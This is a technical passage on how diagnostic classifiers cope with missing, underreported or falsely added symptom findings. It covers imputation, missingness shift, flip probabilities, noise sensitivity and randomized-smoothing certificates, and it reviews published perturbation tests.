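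The LightGBM manual's *Advanced Topics* describes similar behaviour in another boosted-tree program. LightGBM treats NaN as missing and 0 as an ordinary value, unless the user turns on an option that treats every zero as missing.

The file format can also change the meaning of a zero. Sparse formats store only nonzero entries. XGBoost's tree method treats the unstored entries as missing, while its linear method treats them as zeros. Converting the same table to a full format may write out the zeros, which the tree method then treats as real values. A researcher can therefore unintentionally test deleted findings as unknown, or turn every true absence into a missing value.

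#### Imputation

Imputation replaces the gap with an estimate. The 0.4 in the table is a simple example, and more elaborate methods predict each missing finding from the others. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) discusses a result by Le Morvan and colleagues that applies when a developer fills gaps by a fixed rule and trains the classifier on the filled profiles. As the data grow, the classifier's predictions approach the best possible ones for almost any filling rule and any cause of missingness. Filling a yes-no list with zeros must be an exception, because a filled 0 is identical to a real one and the classifier cannot learn to tell them apart. The result also assumes that the gaps in use follow the same pattern as the gaps in training.

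Imputed values can be inaccurate because an imputation program learns from recorded entries, and patients with a recorded value may differ from patients without one. In *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026) gave more weight to recorded patients who resembled those with missing values, which reduced the typical error of the imputed values by 3% on average in simulations.

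When missing findings are recorded as zeros, a program has to identify the missing entries as well as fill them in. Han and colleagues removed some codes from patient records and trained a neural network on the altered records to recognise zeros that were likely to be missing codes. A 0 for diabetes, for example, is much more suspicious in a patient with codes for obesity and high glucose than in a patient with no other codes. Their method recovered removed codes about 2% better than existing methods and improved later predictions by about 0.5%. These gains are small given that the method needs complete records for training.

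#### A missingness indicator

A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 if a value is missing and 0 otherwise. Adding one per symptom would increase the Bangla dataset's inputs from 172 to 344. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, a 2025 study of bloodstream infections from central lines, used indicators both with fixed fill values and with other kinds of imputation.

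In logistic regression, an indicator lets the program learn the fill value. If the entry for loss of smell and taste is 0 and its indicator has a weight of 0.70, the total is the same as with an entry of 0.4. The indicator also lets the classifier use gaps that carry diagnostic information. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a patient with a severe head injury who cannot say which medicines they take.

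One extra weight per finding is often not enough, because the weights of the other findings should change when one is missing. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs that are always equal and have weights α1 and α2. If the first is missing, the best weight for the second becomes α1 + α2. In principle, every combination of missing findings needs its own set of weights, and 172 findings have about 6 × 10^51 combinations. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce the weights based on which findings are missing.

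A researcher can isolate the loss in performance caused by recording missing findings as absent by scoring the same corruption draws twice, once with the deleted findings coded as 0 and once with them coded as unknown. Naive Bayes needs no retraining for this. The score with zeros is the relevant one if a clinic's form records unanswered questions as "no". If the form keeps unanswered questions separate from "no" answers, the score with unknowns is relevant instead.

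### Missingness shift

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes underreporting in the records of a regional healthcare provider. Of 121,329 adults who had taken a COVID-19 test, only 40.5% had a record of vaccination. Public data showed that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many were probably vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider being told. If the tested adults had the same vaccination rate as the region, between 59% and 84% of those with a 0 for vaccination had in fact been vaccinated.

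Now suppose the provider adds a question about vaccination to its intake form. The share of patients with a 1 would jump, although nobody's health had changed. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift, in which the pattern of missing data changes between training and use but the patients and diseases stay the same.

Their model is independent deletion with a separate rate for each finding:

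z_j = x_j × ξ_j, where ξ_j is 0 with probability d_j and 1 otherwise

As before, x_j is the true entry and z_j the recorded one. The source is the place or period that supplied the training data, including outcomes. The target is where the classifier will be used, and it supplies profiles without outcomes. The deletion rate of finding j is s_j in the source and t_j in the target. The aim is to find the predictor with the lowest mean squared error on the target's incomplete profiles, so the outcome y is a number, such as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease.

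#### When the record shows which values are missing

Suppose each record includes ξ, the list of which values are present. The probability of an outcome is then

P(y | recorded values, ξ) = [P(ξ) × P(y, recorded values)] / [P(ξ) × P(recorded values)]

where the other two probabilities describe the true values of the recorded findings. The probability of the gaps, P(ξ), is the only part that differs between source and target, and it cancels. A given profile with given gaps therefore has the same best prediction in both places, and only the frequency of such profiles changes. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift and have well-developed methods for it, such as giving more weight to training cases that resemble those in the target.

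Zhou and colleagues prove this for gaps that are completely random and for gaps that depend only on findings that are never missing. Zhu and colleagues prove it for MCAR and MAR in general. Both results concern the ideal predictor, which real training only approximates. If temperature is never missing in the source data, the model has no training examples without it. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) accordingly warns that models using indicators or imputation can get worse when the pattern of gaps changes.

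#### When it does not

Without ξ, the meaning of a 0 depends on the deletion rate. For the finding with θa = 0.9 and θb = 0.1, and with the two diseases equally common, the numbers are:

| Deletion rate | Contribution of a recorded 1 | Contribution of a recorded 0 | Probability of a after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 50% | +2.2 | −0.5 | 37% |
| 90% | +2.2 | −0.1 | 48% |

A recorded 1 is equally informative at every deletion rate, because deletion reduces its frequency in both diseases by the same factor. A 0 becomes weaker evidence as more of the zeros are false. Naive Bayes trained on records with a steady 50% deletion rate handles this correctly without special code. It estimates the frequencies as 0.45 and 0.05, which give the −0.5 in the table. If it is then used at a clinic with complete records, it will give too little weight to every true absence. Most deletion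 tests create the opposite error, because a classifier trained on complete records gives too much weight to the zeros in incomplete ones.

#### Two redundant findings

Zhou and colleagues show how bad the mismatch can get with an example in which two measurements always have the same value, Z. Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Z plus random noise with variance 1. In the source, the first measurement is missing with probability 1 − ε and the second with probability ε, where ε is small. In the target, these rates are swapped, as if one clinic nearly always ordered one test and another clinic its equivalent. Missing values appear as 0.

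The best linear predictor in the source has these weights:

first: ε / (1 − ε + ε²)

second: (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε²)

At ε = 0.1 they are 0.11 and 0.99. The predictor relies almost entirely on the second measurement, which the target hardly ever records. Its mean squared error in the target is:

| ε | Best linear predictor for the target | Best linear predictor from the source | Guessing the mean |
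|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the limit, the source predictor does no better than predicting the mean for everyone, even though the target's records contain all the information needed for a good prediction.

The failure is specific to linear predictors. In a simulation with yes-no findings, boosted trees trained on the source did as well as those trained on the target. A tree can learn the rule "either finding is 1", which works in both. Two zeros also mean the same thing in both, because a person with both findings has the same probability, ε(1 − ε), of having both recorded as absent.

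Flexible models can also have this problem. In a second example, the source data are complete, but the first input is always missing in the target data. The source predictor uses the first input to cancel an irrelevant part of the second. For instance, let X1 have variance 1, let X2 = −3 × X1 + noise, and let the outcome be 3 × X1 + X2 + more noise, where each noise term also has variance 1. When X1 is always recorded as 0, the cancellation stops and the error is 10, compared with 2 for guessing the mean. Other constants can make this ratio arbitrarily large. In a simulation of this kind, boosted trees trained on the source had more than twice the error of boosted trees trained on the target.

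#### What the data reveal without the missingness rates

The recorded data alone are not enough to determine the deletion rate. If 25% of profiles contain a finding, it could be present in 50% of patients and deleted from half their records, or present in 25% and never deleted. If the rate is known, the complete distribution can be recovered. A profile recorded with every finding present must have had no deletions, so dividing its frequency by the probability of keeping every finding gives its true frequency. The same calculation is then applied to profiles with one finding recorded as absent, then two, and so on, each time subtracting the cases that originally had more findings.

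A comparison of source and target gets around the unknown rates. If q_j is the true share of patients with finding j, the recorded shares are (1 − s_j)q_j and (1 − t_j)q_j. Dividing one by the other removes q_j:

ρ_j = recorded share in target / recorded share in source = (1 − t_j) / (1 − s_j)

Zhou and colleagues prove that these ratios and the source data are enough to determine how profiles and outcomes occur together in the target, even if the true rates are unknown. If the target is missing more of every finding, the developer can randomly delete recorded findings from the source to match, then train any kind of model on the result. For example, if 40% of source profiles and 30% of target profiles contain a cough, the ratio is 0.75, so the developer deletes a random quarter of the recorded coughs and does the same for the other findings at their own rates. *MIRRAMS* (2025) also removes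 values from the training data, but to prepare for shifts that the developer cannot measure beforehand.

Deletion cannot imitate a target with more complete records, such as the provider with the new intake form. Linear models have a correction that works in both directions. The usual least-squares weights depend on A, the table of average products between pairs of inputs, and b, the list of average products between each input and the outcome. The target's profiles supply A without any outcomes. The list b needs outcomes, so it comes from the source, with each entry multiplied by its ratio:

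target weights = A(target)^(−1) × [ρ × b(source)]

(The formula in the paper's main text has 1 − ρ in place of ρ, but the appendix derivation gives ρ.) In the redundant-measurements example with ε = 0.1, the ratios are 9 and 1/9. They turn the source's b values of 0.1 and 0.9 into the target's 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights swap as they should.

Estimating the ratios accurately takes a lot of data. With 1,000 profiles from each place, a ratio of 1 for a symptom that appears in 5% of profiles has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.4.

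### The assumption of random underreporting

The identification results and the linear correction assume what Zhou and colleagues call "underreporting completely at random", which means that each finding has a constant deletion rate in each place, and whether it is lost does not depend on the patient's disease, other findings or other gaps. The results and the correction also assume that there are no false additions and that the two places have the same patients and diseases. A random deletion test makes the same assumptions about its errors.

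The correction works when the assumptions hold. Zhou and colleagues took the inputs of three public datasets, simulated outcomes and deleted values at random, deleting more in the target. The correction lowered the error of linear models, measured as a fraction of the outcome's variance, from 0.44 to 0.42, from 0.37 to 0.34 and from 0.35 to 0.32.

The correction did not help on real records. Linear models were trained to predict death within 48 hours in one intensive-care hospital and tested in another. The correction roughly tripled their squared error in both directions and made their ranking of patients by risk slightly worse. The estimated ratios suggest that the method may have mistaken differences between the hospitals' patients for underreporting, since it treats all differences in recorded shares that way. One hospital recorded 14.1% of patients as African American and 19.4% as being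 in a neurological unit, compared with 7.1% and 31.5% in the other. Filling in the zeros also failed. The imputation program treated every 0 as a gap and, because only 1s remained, filled every gap with a 1, which left the inputs useless.

Whether a disease is recorded also depends on the patient. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used the UK Biobank, a research project that tested participants' blood whether or not a doctor saw a need. Among people whose results were in the disease range, 19% had no record of diabetes, 32% no record of kidney disease and 62% no record of anaemia. Some may have had a borderline result that a doctor judged not to need a diagnosis. But the gaps were far from random. Jeong and colleagues used earlier records to predict who would have a diabetes record. Among people with diabetes-range results, 20% of those in the lowest tenth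 of predictions had such a record, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, 23% of the mildest cases and 54% of the most severe were recorded within five years. When severe cases are more likely to be recorded, a 0 is stronger evidence against severe anaemia than against mild anaemia, so no single deletion rate can represent both.

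## Why some predictions survive random errors and others flip

Random errors can change a patient's score, but the prediction flips only if the score crosses the classifier's threshold. The risk of a flip therefore depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how much each finding contributes to the score.

### The change in a linear score

Take a classifier that adds up a constant and a weight w_j for every finding that is present, and predicts the disease if the total S is above a threshold T. The COVID-19 classifier works this way. Under independent deletion at rate d, each present finding takes its weight out of the total with probability d. Under false addition at rate a, each absent finding puts its weight in with probability a. The errors are independent, so their means and variances add up:

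mean change = −d × (sum of w_j over present findings) + a × (sum of w_j over absent findings)

variance of the change = d(1 − d) × (sum of w_j² over present findings) + a(1 − a) × (sum of w_j² over absent findings)

The variance depends on the squared weights, so it is larger when the same total weight is concentrated in fewer findings. One finding with a weight of 3 adds three times as much variance as three findings with a weight of 1 each, although both add 3 to the score.

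A sum of many small independent changes is close to a normal distribution. For a patient whose score S is above T, this gives

chance of a flip ≈ Φ(−(S − T + mean change) / standard deviation of the change)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) uses the same approximation, which it credits to Wang and Manning, for a logistic regression whose inputs disappear at random.

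With more than two diseases, S is the top disease's score minus a rival's, and T is zero. Naive Bayes treats a deleted finding as evidence of absence, so w_j is the finding's contribution when present minus its contribution when absent.

### Two patients with the same score

Suppose two patients both have a score of 3.0, the threshold is 1.0 and the constant is zero. One, the balanced patient, has five findings worth 0.6 each. The other, the hallmark patient, has one finding worth 2.6 and four worth 0.1 each. At a deletion rate of 20%, both scores fall by 0.6 on average.

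The balanced patient still has a score of 1.2 after losing three findings, and flips only after losing four or five. The chance of that is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067, or 0.7%

The hallmark patient flips whenever the large finding disappears, which leaves at most 0.4, and never otherwise. The chance is 20%, about 30 times as high. The difference also depends on the deletion rate:

| Deletion rate | Balanced patient flips | Hallmark patient flips |
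|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 70% | 53% | 70% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |

Halving the deletion rate from 20% to 10% halves the hallmark patient's risk but cuts the balanced patient's risk by a factor of 15. A test set of balanced patients therefore produces a robustness curve that stays flat at low rates and then drops steeply, while hallmark patients produce a straight line. Above a deletion rate of about 87%, the hallmark patient is slightly safer because that patient needs only one surviving finding, while the balanced patient needs two.

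The normal approximation gives a risk of 0.5% for the balanced patient and 9% for the hallmark patient, which is less than half the hallmark patient's actual risk. It fails there because the hallmark patient's score after deletion is near either 3 or 0.4, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. The Berry–Esseen theorem (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*) limits the approximation's error by the size of the largest term relative to the spread of the whole sum. Each of the balanced patient's findings has 45% of the total standard deviation, but the hallmark patient's large finding has 99.7%, so the limit is almost useless for the hallmark patient. The limit also gets weaker at low deletion rates, because a sum of rare events needs more terms before it looks normal.

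The normal approximation can also overestimate the chance of a flip. The 40-year-old woman from the COVID-19 example has a total of 0.73, to which loss of smell and taste contributes 1.75. Without her other two symptoms, her total would still be 0.03, just above the threshold of zero. Her prediction therefore flips exactly when loss of smell and taste is deleted, which happens in 20% of draws at a deletion rate of 20%, whereas the approximation gives 37%.

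The approximation is unnecessary for profiles this short. Deletion can leave only 32 possible combinations of five present findings, and each combination missing m findings has probability d^m × (1 − d)^(5 − m). Running the classifier on all 32 profiles and adding up the probabilities of those that flip the prediction gives the exact probability of a flip, for any type of classifier and without random draws.

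#### False additions

The normal approximation works better for long lists of absent findings. Suppose the balanced patient has 160 absent findings, half with a weight of 0.6 and half with a weight of −0.6 because they point to another disease. False additions at 5% then add eight findings on average. The mean score stays the same, but the added weights rarely cancel exactly, so the standard deviation rises to 1.65 and the prediction flips in roughly one draw in ten. Deletion at 5% would flip it in only three draws in 100,000.

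### Redundancy and hallmark findings

When the deletion rate is very low, a profile rarely loses more than one finding, so the chance of a flip is approximately the deletion rate times the number of findings whose loss alone would change the prediction. A researcher can count these by removing each finding in turn and checking whether the prediction changes. The hallmark patient has one such finding, and the balanced patient has none.

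*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) applied this procedure to written descriptions. The classifier was a language model with nine billion parameters, trained further to choose among 24 diseases. Ahmed wrote four descriptions and removed one clause at a time. Removing the clause about dry, silvery, peeling scales lowered the probability of psoriasis from more than 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model gave 99.59% to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection. Removing any other clause from that description made almost no difference. In the arthritis description, only removing the painful joint swelling changed the diagnosis, and the probability of arthritis fell from 98.7% to 8.2%. The remaining text mentioned a stiff neck, weak muscles and trouble walking, and the model divided most of its probability between cervical spondylosis (39%) and a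 drug reaction (37%).

The asthma and malaria descriptions had several clauses that each supported the diagnosis, and removing any one clause changed the probability by at most 0.02 percentage points. That does not show how much the probability would change if two or three clauses were missing. Ahmed chose and wrote all four descriptions to illustrate the two patterns, so they cannot be used to estimate how common either pattern is.

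Nushra and colleagues deleted different numbers of symptoms from the Bangla test profiles and measured how far their naive Bayes classifier's probability for its original diagnosis fell. They compared random deletions with deletions of the symptoms that contributed most to the diagnosis:

| Symptoms deleted | Average fall, random symptoms | Average fall, most important symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 10.2 points |
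| 2 | 20.1 points | 33.5 points |
| 3 | 43.1 points | 59.2 points |
| 5 | 78.4 points | 90.8 points |

The average fell by 6.5 points with the first random deletion, another 13.6 with the second and another 23 with the third. The drops grow because the symptoms are redundant. The remaining symptoms can compensate for one that is missing, but each further deletion leaves fewer to do so. The gap between the two columns also shows that the symptoms are not interchangeable.

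#### Spreading the weight

The balanced and hallmark patients could be the same person, scored by two classifiers that weight the same five findings differently. Training can therefore affect robustness. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, argued against putting too much weight on any one input. They simulated data with 20 inputs, where one had a true weight of 5 and the other 19 had weights of −2. As they deleted the strong input from more of the test cases, the error of a standard linear classifier rose steadily. They also trained a classifier to minimise its loss when the most damaging input is deleted from each training case, and its error stayed roughly constant. They chose this worst-case training because random deletion might be the wrong model of how inputs go missing.

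Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, pursued the same aim by limiting the size of every weight, so that the classifier has to use more of the inputs. One of their motivating examples is a diagnostic system whose developers ran every test on every training patient, although later patients may lack some tests because of technical problems or their insurance. Common training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights or the sum of their absolute sizes, and both can leave one input with most of the weight. Penalising absolute sizes also tends to set many weights to zero, which makes a classifier easier to interpret but leaves it fewer other inputs to rely on when one is missing or wrong.

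A ceiling on the weights helps only if other inputs carry the same information, and Dekel and colleagues call this redundancy a necessary condition for their approach. If silvery scales are the only recorded difference between psoriasis and impetigo, no choice of weights can make up for a missing record of them. A clinic could make the question about scales compulsory on its form. Spreading the weight can also reduce accuracy on complete profiles if one finding is much more informative than the others.

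### Noise sensitivity

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem for Boolean functions, which turn a list of bits into a single bit. A classifier that maps yes-no findings to "disease" or "no disease" is a Boolean function. The noise sensitivity of a function at rate δ is the probability that its output changes when each input bit flips independently with probability δ. In corruption tests, this is the changed-prediction rate under symmetric toggling. The standard theory assumes that the original bits are uniform, meaning that each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

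O'Donnell and Tan give results for three simple rules, which translate as follows:

- One decisive input: the output copies one bit and ignores the rest. It changes with probability δ.
- Parity: the output depends on whether the number of 1s among k inputs is odd or even, so every single flip reverses it. It changes with probability [1 − (1 − 2δ)^k] / 2.
- Majority: the output is whichever value is more common. For a large number of inputs, it changes with probability arccos(1 − 2δ) / π, with the angle in radians.

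If the bits are coded as +1 and −1, the majority flips when noise changes the sign of their sum. With many inputs, the sums before and after the noise behave like a pair of normal variables with correlation 1 − 2δ. We can represent them as two vectors separated by an angle of arccos(1 − 2δ). The sums have opposite signs when a random line through the origin separates the vectors, which gives the majority formula, arccos(1 − 2δ)/π.

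Most diagnostic scores weight their inputs unequally, so they fall between a rule decided by one input and a simple majority. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* that every weighted majority becomes stable as the noise level δ gets small, at a rate that does not depend on the weights or the number of inputs. They proved that the probability of a changed result is at most a constant times δ^(1/4). Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, improved this bound to 2√δ for any weights and any threshold. The exponent of 1/2 is the best possible, because a simple majority changes with a probability of about 0.64√δ when δ is small.

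| Rule | Chance of a change at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| One decisive input | 5% |
| Majority of many inputs | 14.4% |
| Parity of 5 inputs | 20.5% |
| Parity of 20 inputs | 43.9% |
| Any weighted threshold rule | at most 44.7% |

The limit of 44.7% is loose at this noise level, but it holds whether there are 20 inputs or 20,000. Parity has no such limit, because with enough inputs, its output after the noise predicts its original output no better than a coin toss, however small δ is.

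#### Why majority looks worse than one decisive input

In the table, a majority of many inputs is almost three times as fragile as one decisive input, which seems to contradict the example of the two patients. The table agrees with the theory, which shows that copying one input is the most stable of all rules that give both answers equally often. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) concludes that "if we want to maximize robustness, then a dictator should decide". But if no single input may have a large influence on the output, no rule is appreciably more stable than majority, as *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes.

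The conflict comes from the assumption of uniform inputs. If each vote is a coin toss, many elections are nearly tied, and a few flipped votes can reverse them. A majority of five inputs is small enough to check by hand. At δ = 0.05:

| Split of the five inputs | Share of uniform profiles | Chance that the majority changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 31% | 1.3% |
| 3 to 2 | 63% | 12.9% |
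| All profiles | 100% | 8.5% |

A prediction that depends on a single input flips in 5% of draws, whatever the other four inputs are. A majority vote flips more often than that in close cases and much less often in clear ones. When the inputs are uniformly distributed, nearly two thirds of cases are close.

A disease tends to produce several of its findings together, so patients' profiles are not uniformly random. Suppose each of the five findings occurs in 90% of patients with disease A and 10% of patients with disease B. The findings are then all present or all absent in 59% of profiles, and only 8% split 3 to 2. The same majority rule changes its output in 1.6% of draws, compared with 5% for a rule that uses one of the findings. In the Bangla data, the average profile has about five of 172 symptoms, whereas uniformly random inputs would average 86.

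Noise sensitivity therefore depends on both the rule and the population. A clinic that sees mostly textbook cases and a specialist who sees mostly ambiguous referrals could measure very different flip rates for the same classifier. The balanced patient's prediction was also stable partly because the score of 3.0 was far from the threshold. If the score were 1.2, from two findings worth 0.6 each, losing either finding would change the prediction. At a deletion rate of 20%, this would happen in 36% of draws.

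### Trees and interactions

Losing a given finding subtracts the same amount from a linear score in every profile, but in a decision tree it can also change which findings the tree checks next. Suppose a tree starts with fever, then checks for a rash if there is a fever and for joint pain if there is not. If fever is missing from the profile of a patient with fever and a rash, the tree checks for joint pain instead and never uses the rash, even though the rash is still in the profile.

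A tree's output can change only if an answer along the patient's path changes. If the path has k questions and symmetric toggling flips each answer with probability δ, the output changes with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k. At δ = 0.05, this bound is 14% for three questions and 40% for ten. Deletion can change only "yes" answers, so it cannot affect a diagnosis the tree reaches through "no" answers alone.

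Trees can also represent combinations that a linear score cannot, and the type of combination strongly affects whether a prediction survives random errors. The table compares three rules. The deletion column is for a patient with both fever and a rash, and the addition column is for a patient with neither.

| Condition in the tree | Lost at 20% deletion | Falsely met at 2% false addition |
|---|---|---|
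| Fever | 20% | 2% |
| Fever and rash | 36% | 0.04% |
| Fever or rash | 4% | 4% |

Requiring both findings protects against false additions but makes deletions more harmful. Accepting either finding has the opposite effect. A classifier can therefore do well in a deletion test and badly in an addition test, or the reverse, depending on which combinations its training data favoured. Training on complete profiles does little to encourage a decision tree to accept either finding, because a single finding is already enough.

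In a boosted-tree classifier, if an error sends one tree down the wrong branch, the other trees reduce the effect on the prediction. This protection is weaker if many trees use the same finding, because an error in that finding changes them together, much as if it had one large weight. The formulas for the mean and variance do not apply to a sum of trees, but the exact calculation over all combinations of surviving findings does.

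### Diseases that fail behind a good average

A robustness curve averages over patients with very different risks. A hypothetical test might include 24 equally common diseases. Patients with 21 of them resemble the balanced patient, and patients with the other three resemble the hallmark patient. If every intact prediction is correct, deletion at 20% lowers accuracy by only 3.1 points, but sensitivity falls by less than one point for the 21 diseases and by 20 points for the other three. If a clinic's form then omits the three hallmark questions, the classifier misses every patient with those three diseases, and accuracy falls by 12.5 points.

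The effect is even harder to see with more diseases. Most diseases in the Bangla test set are represented by only one of its 116 profiles, so if one of these diseases fails in every draw, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. A drop of 8.6 points could mean that ten such diseases fail in every draw or that the classifier gets each patient wrong in 8.6% of draws, and the accuracy curve would look the same in both cases.

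In Ahmed's results, which are for intact descriptions, a moderate average hid complete failure on some diseases. Before the additional training, the language model had an accuracy of 62.9% on 240 test cases, ten for each disease. It identified all the cases of arthritis, varicose veins and haemorrhoids, but none of the 30 cases of bronchial asthma, fungal infection and drug reaction. The macro-F1 of about 60% also hid these failures.

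A separate curve for each disease would show which ones lose sensitivity as corruption increases. With 85 diseases, it is more practical to report how many fall below a stated sensitivity at each corruption rate, and to name them. Listing the findings whose removal alone changes the prediction would also help a clinic identify the questions its staff must not skip.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

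A random-perturbation test estimates how often errors change a prediction. A robustness certificate instead guarantees that no combination of errors up to a stated number can change it. Randomized smoothing produces such guarantees by making random corruption part of the classifier. For each patient, the resulting smoothed classifier corrupts the profile many times, runs the original classifier on every corrupted copy, and returns the most common diagnosis.

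Bojchevski and colleagues developed a version with separate probabilities for deleting a finding and adding a false one. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every profile made from the original by removing up to r_d findings and adding up to r_a.

The calculation is short when the smoothing uses only deletion, at rate d. Let p be the share of votes for the winning diagnosis, and suppose that r particular findings are missing from the profile. In a share d^r of the draws from the full profile, the random deletion removes those r findings anyway. Those draws look exactly like draws from the reduced profile. Even if all the votes for other diagnoses came from them, the winner's share for the reduced profile would be at least

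1 − (1 − p) / d^r

If this is above one half, the winner cannot change. The argument depends only on the classifier's votes, so it works for linear scores, trees and neural networks.

For the balanced patient and d = 0.2, p is 99.3%. The formula guarantees at least 83% of the vote after any two losses but only 16% after three, so the certificate covers two losses. The true limit is three losses, because the two remaining findings both survive the smoothing in 64% of draws. The hallmark patient gets no certificate, because p is 80% and certifying even one deletion would require 90%.

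Stronger smoothing gives larger guarantees as long as the vote remains decisive. Bojchevski and colleagues measured this on a network of research papers, where the inputs were the words in each abstract. The table gives the largest guaranteed number of changes of each kind, averaged over the papers:

| Deletion rate in smoothing | Addition rate in smoothing | Deletions guaranteed | Additions guaranteed |
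|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 1% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 0% | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Separate rates helped because the word lists, like symptom profiles, were mostly zeros. But each abstract contained about 50 of the 2,879 words, so many words remained even after heavy deletion. A patient with only five findings can lose far fewer. At a deletion rate of 80%, the balanced patient keeps the two findings needed for a positive prediction in only 26% of draws, so the smoothed classifier returns the wrong answer even when the original input has no errors.

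Short profiles also limit what any certificate can guarantee. A prediction for a patient with five findings can be certified against five deletions only if the classifier gives the same diagnosis to an empty profile, so only one diagnosis can have this guarantee. Similarly, if two diseases differ by a single symptom, a classifier that tells them apart cannot be certified against the loss of that symptom.

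For an incomplete record, the number of guaranteed additions matters because the patient's true profile is the recorded one plus the missing findings. If a prediction is guaranteed for two additions, restoring any two missing findings would not change it. Smoothing by deletion alone needs a deletion rate above 50% to guarantee even one addition.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a clinic that runs the original classifier once per patient does not benefit from it. The guarantee is also subject to sampling error. Bojchevski and colleagues estimated the vote shares from a million random copies of each input, at a 99% confidence level. A profile without a certificate may still have a stable prediction, as the balanced patient's third deletion shows.

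Neither a low changed-prediction rate nor a certificate is evidence that the diagnosis is correct, since a classifier that gives everyone the same diagnosis never changes its prediction and qualifies for every certificate.

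## What published perturbation tests found

Published perturbation tests use different data, corruption rules and rates, so comparing accuracy losses across studies does not show which classifiers are more robust. Comparisons within a study are fairer because all the classifiers receive inputs with the same kind of corruption. The October 2026 Bangla study by Nushra and colleagues is closest to the tests described so far, since it deletes and adds symptoms independently in yes-no profiles. Two older studies, from 2018 and 2022, used simulated patients and blood measurements.

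### Lost and false symptoms in the Bangla profiles

The table gives accuracy at the harshest deletion and false-addition levels that Nushra and colleagues tested. Those scores come from one split of the data, while the scores on intact inputs are averages over ten. The ensemble averages the probabilities of several classifiers.

| Classifier | Intact profiles | 30% of symptoms kept | 2% false additions |
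|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 41.2% | 89.6% |
| Ensemble | 97.2% | 40.9% | 94.1% |
| Logistic regression | 97.4% | 35.2% | 94.7% |
| XGBoost | 95.5% | 34.6% | 90.5% |
| LightGBM | 95.3% | 25.2% | 91.6% |

Naive Bayes does best after heavy deletion, but after false additions it does worst and logistic regression does best. Under heavy deletion, naive Bayes leads LightGBM by 16 points, well outside the margin of error, which is about 9 points if the two classifiers' results have a correlation of 0.5. Under false addition, logistic regression leads naive Bayes by 5 points, or six patients, which is about the same as the margin of error. The classifiers were trained on a single split, so another training set might change both gaps.

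The two harshest levels change about the same number of entries per profile, with 3.5 symptoms lost at one and 3.3 false symptoms added at the other. Both figures depend on the earlier estimate of five symptoms per profile, which was inferred, not reported. That estimate averages over diseases rather than patients, because each disease contributed 50 artificial profiles regardless of how many real ones it had.

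Deleting a symptom does much more harm than adding a false one. Naive Bayes loses about 16 points per deleted symptom and 2.4 per false one, logistic regression loses 18 and 0.8, and LightGBM loses 20 and 1.1. Each figure is the loss at the harshest level divided by the number of symptoms changed, so it is an average, and the first deletion does less harm than the third.

A patient with three false symptoms still has all five true ones, and the false ones rarely point to the same wrong disease because they come at random from 167 absent symptoms. A patient who loses three or four symptoms has only one or two left to distinguish 85 diseases, and at this deletion rate about 17% of five-symptom profiles are empty. The most common disease has six of the 116 test profiles, so a classifier can get at most 5% of the empty profiles right. Naive Bayes must therefore have been right for about half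 of the profiles that still had symptoms, most of which had only one or two.

The weakness of naive Bayes under false additions may come from the way it handles rare events. The program adds a small constant α to its counts so that no frequency is exactly zero:

θ = (number of patients with the finding + α) / (number of patients + 2α)

When Nushra and colleagues trained naive Bayes on real profiles only, α = 0.01 worked much better than the usual value of 1. If the noise-trained version also used 0.01, and a disease had seven real and 50 artificial training profiles, a symptom that never occurred in them would get a frequency of 0.0002, while one that occurred by chance in a single artificial profile would get 0.018. One false symptom could then make a wrong disease a hundred times more likely relative to the right one, only because the training noise happened to add that symptom to one of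 the wrong disease's profiles.

### Withheld findings in simulated cases

Ravuri and colleagues tested programs on cases they simulated from a medical expert system, a program that applies rules written by physicians. Its knowledge base goes back to Internist-1, a diagnostic program from the early 1980s. The version used in the corruption tests covers 250 diseases and 1,653 findings, excluding laboratory results. They simulated 400,000 cases and kept about a tenth for testing, so sampling error is at most half a percentage point.

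On intact cases without laboratory results, a neural network trained on the simulated cases had an accuracy of 92%, compared with 71% for the expert system and 82% for a probabilistic method that, like naive Bayes, treats findings as independent within a disease.

Randomly removing one to five findings did little harm to the expert system or the probabilistic method. The network's performance fell more as the share of corrupted cases rose, but it still outperformed both. The test was mild, however, because even at the harshest setting the average case had only 1.5 changes, while the paper's eight example cases averaged ten findings.

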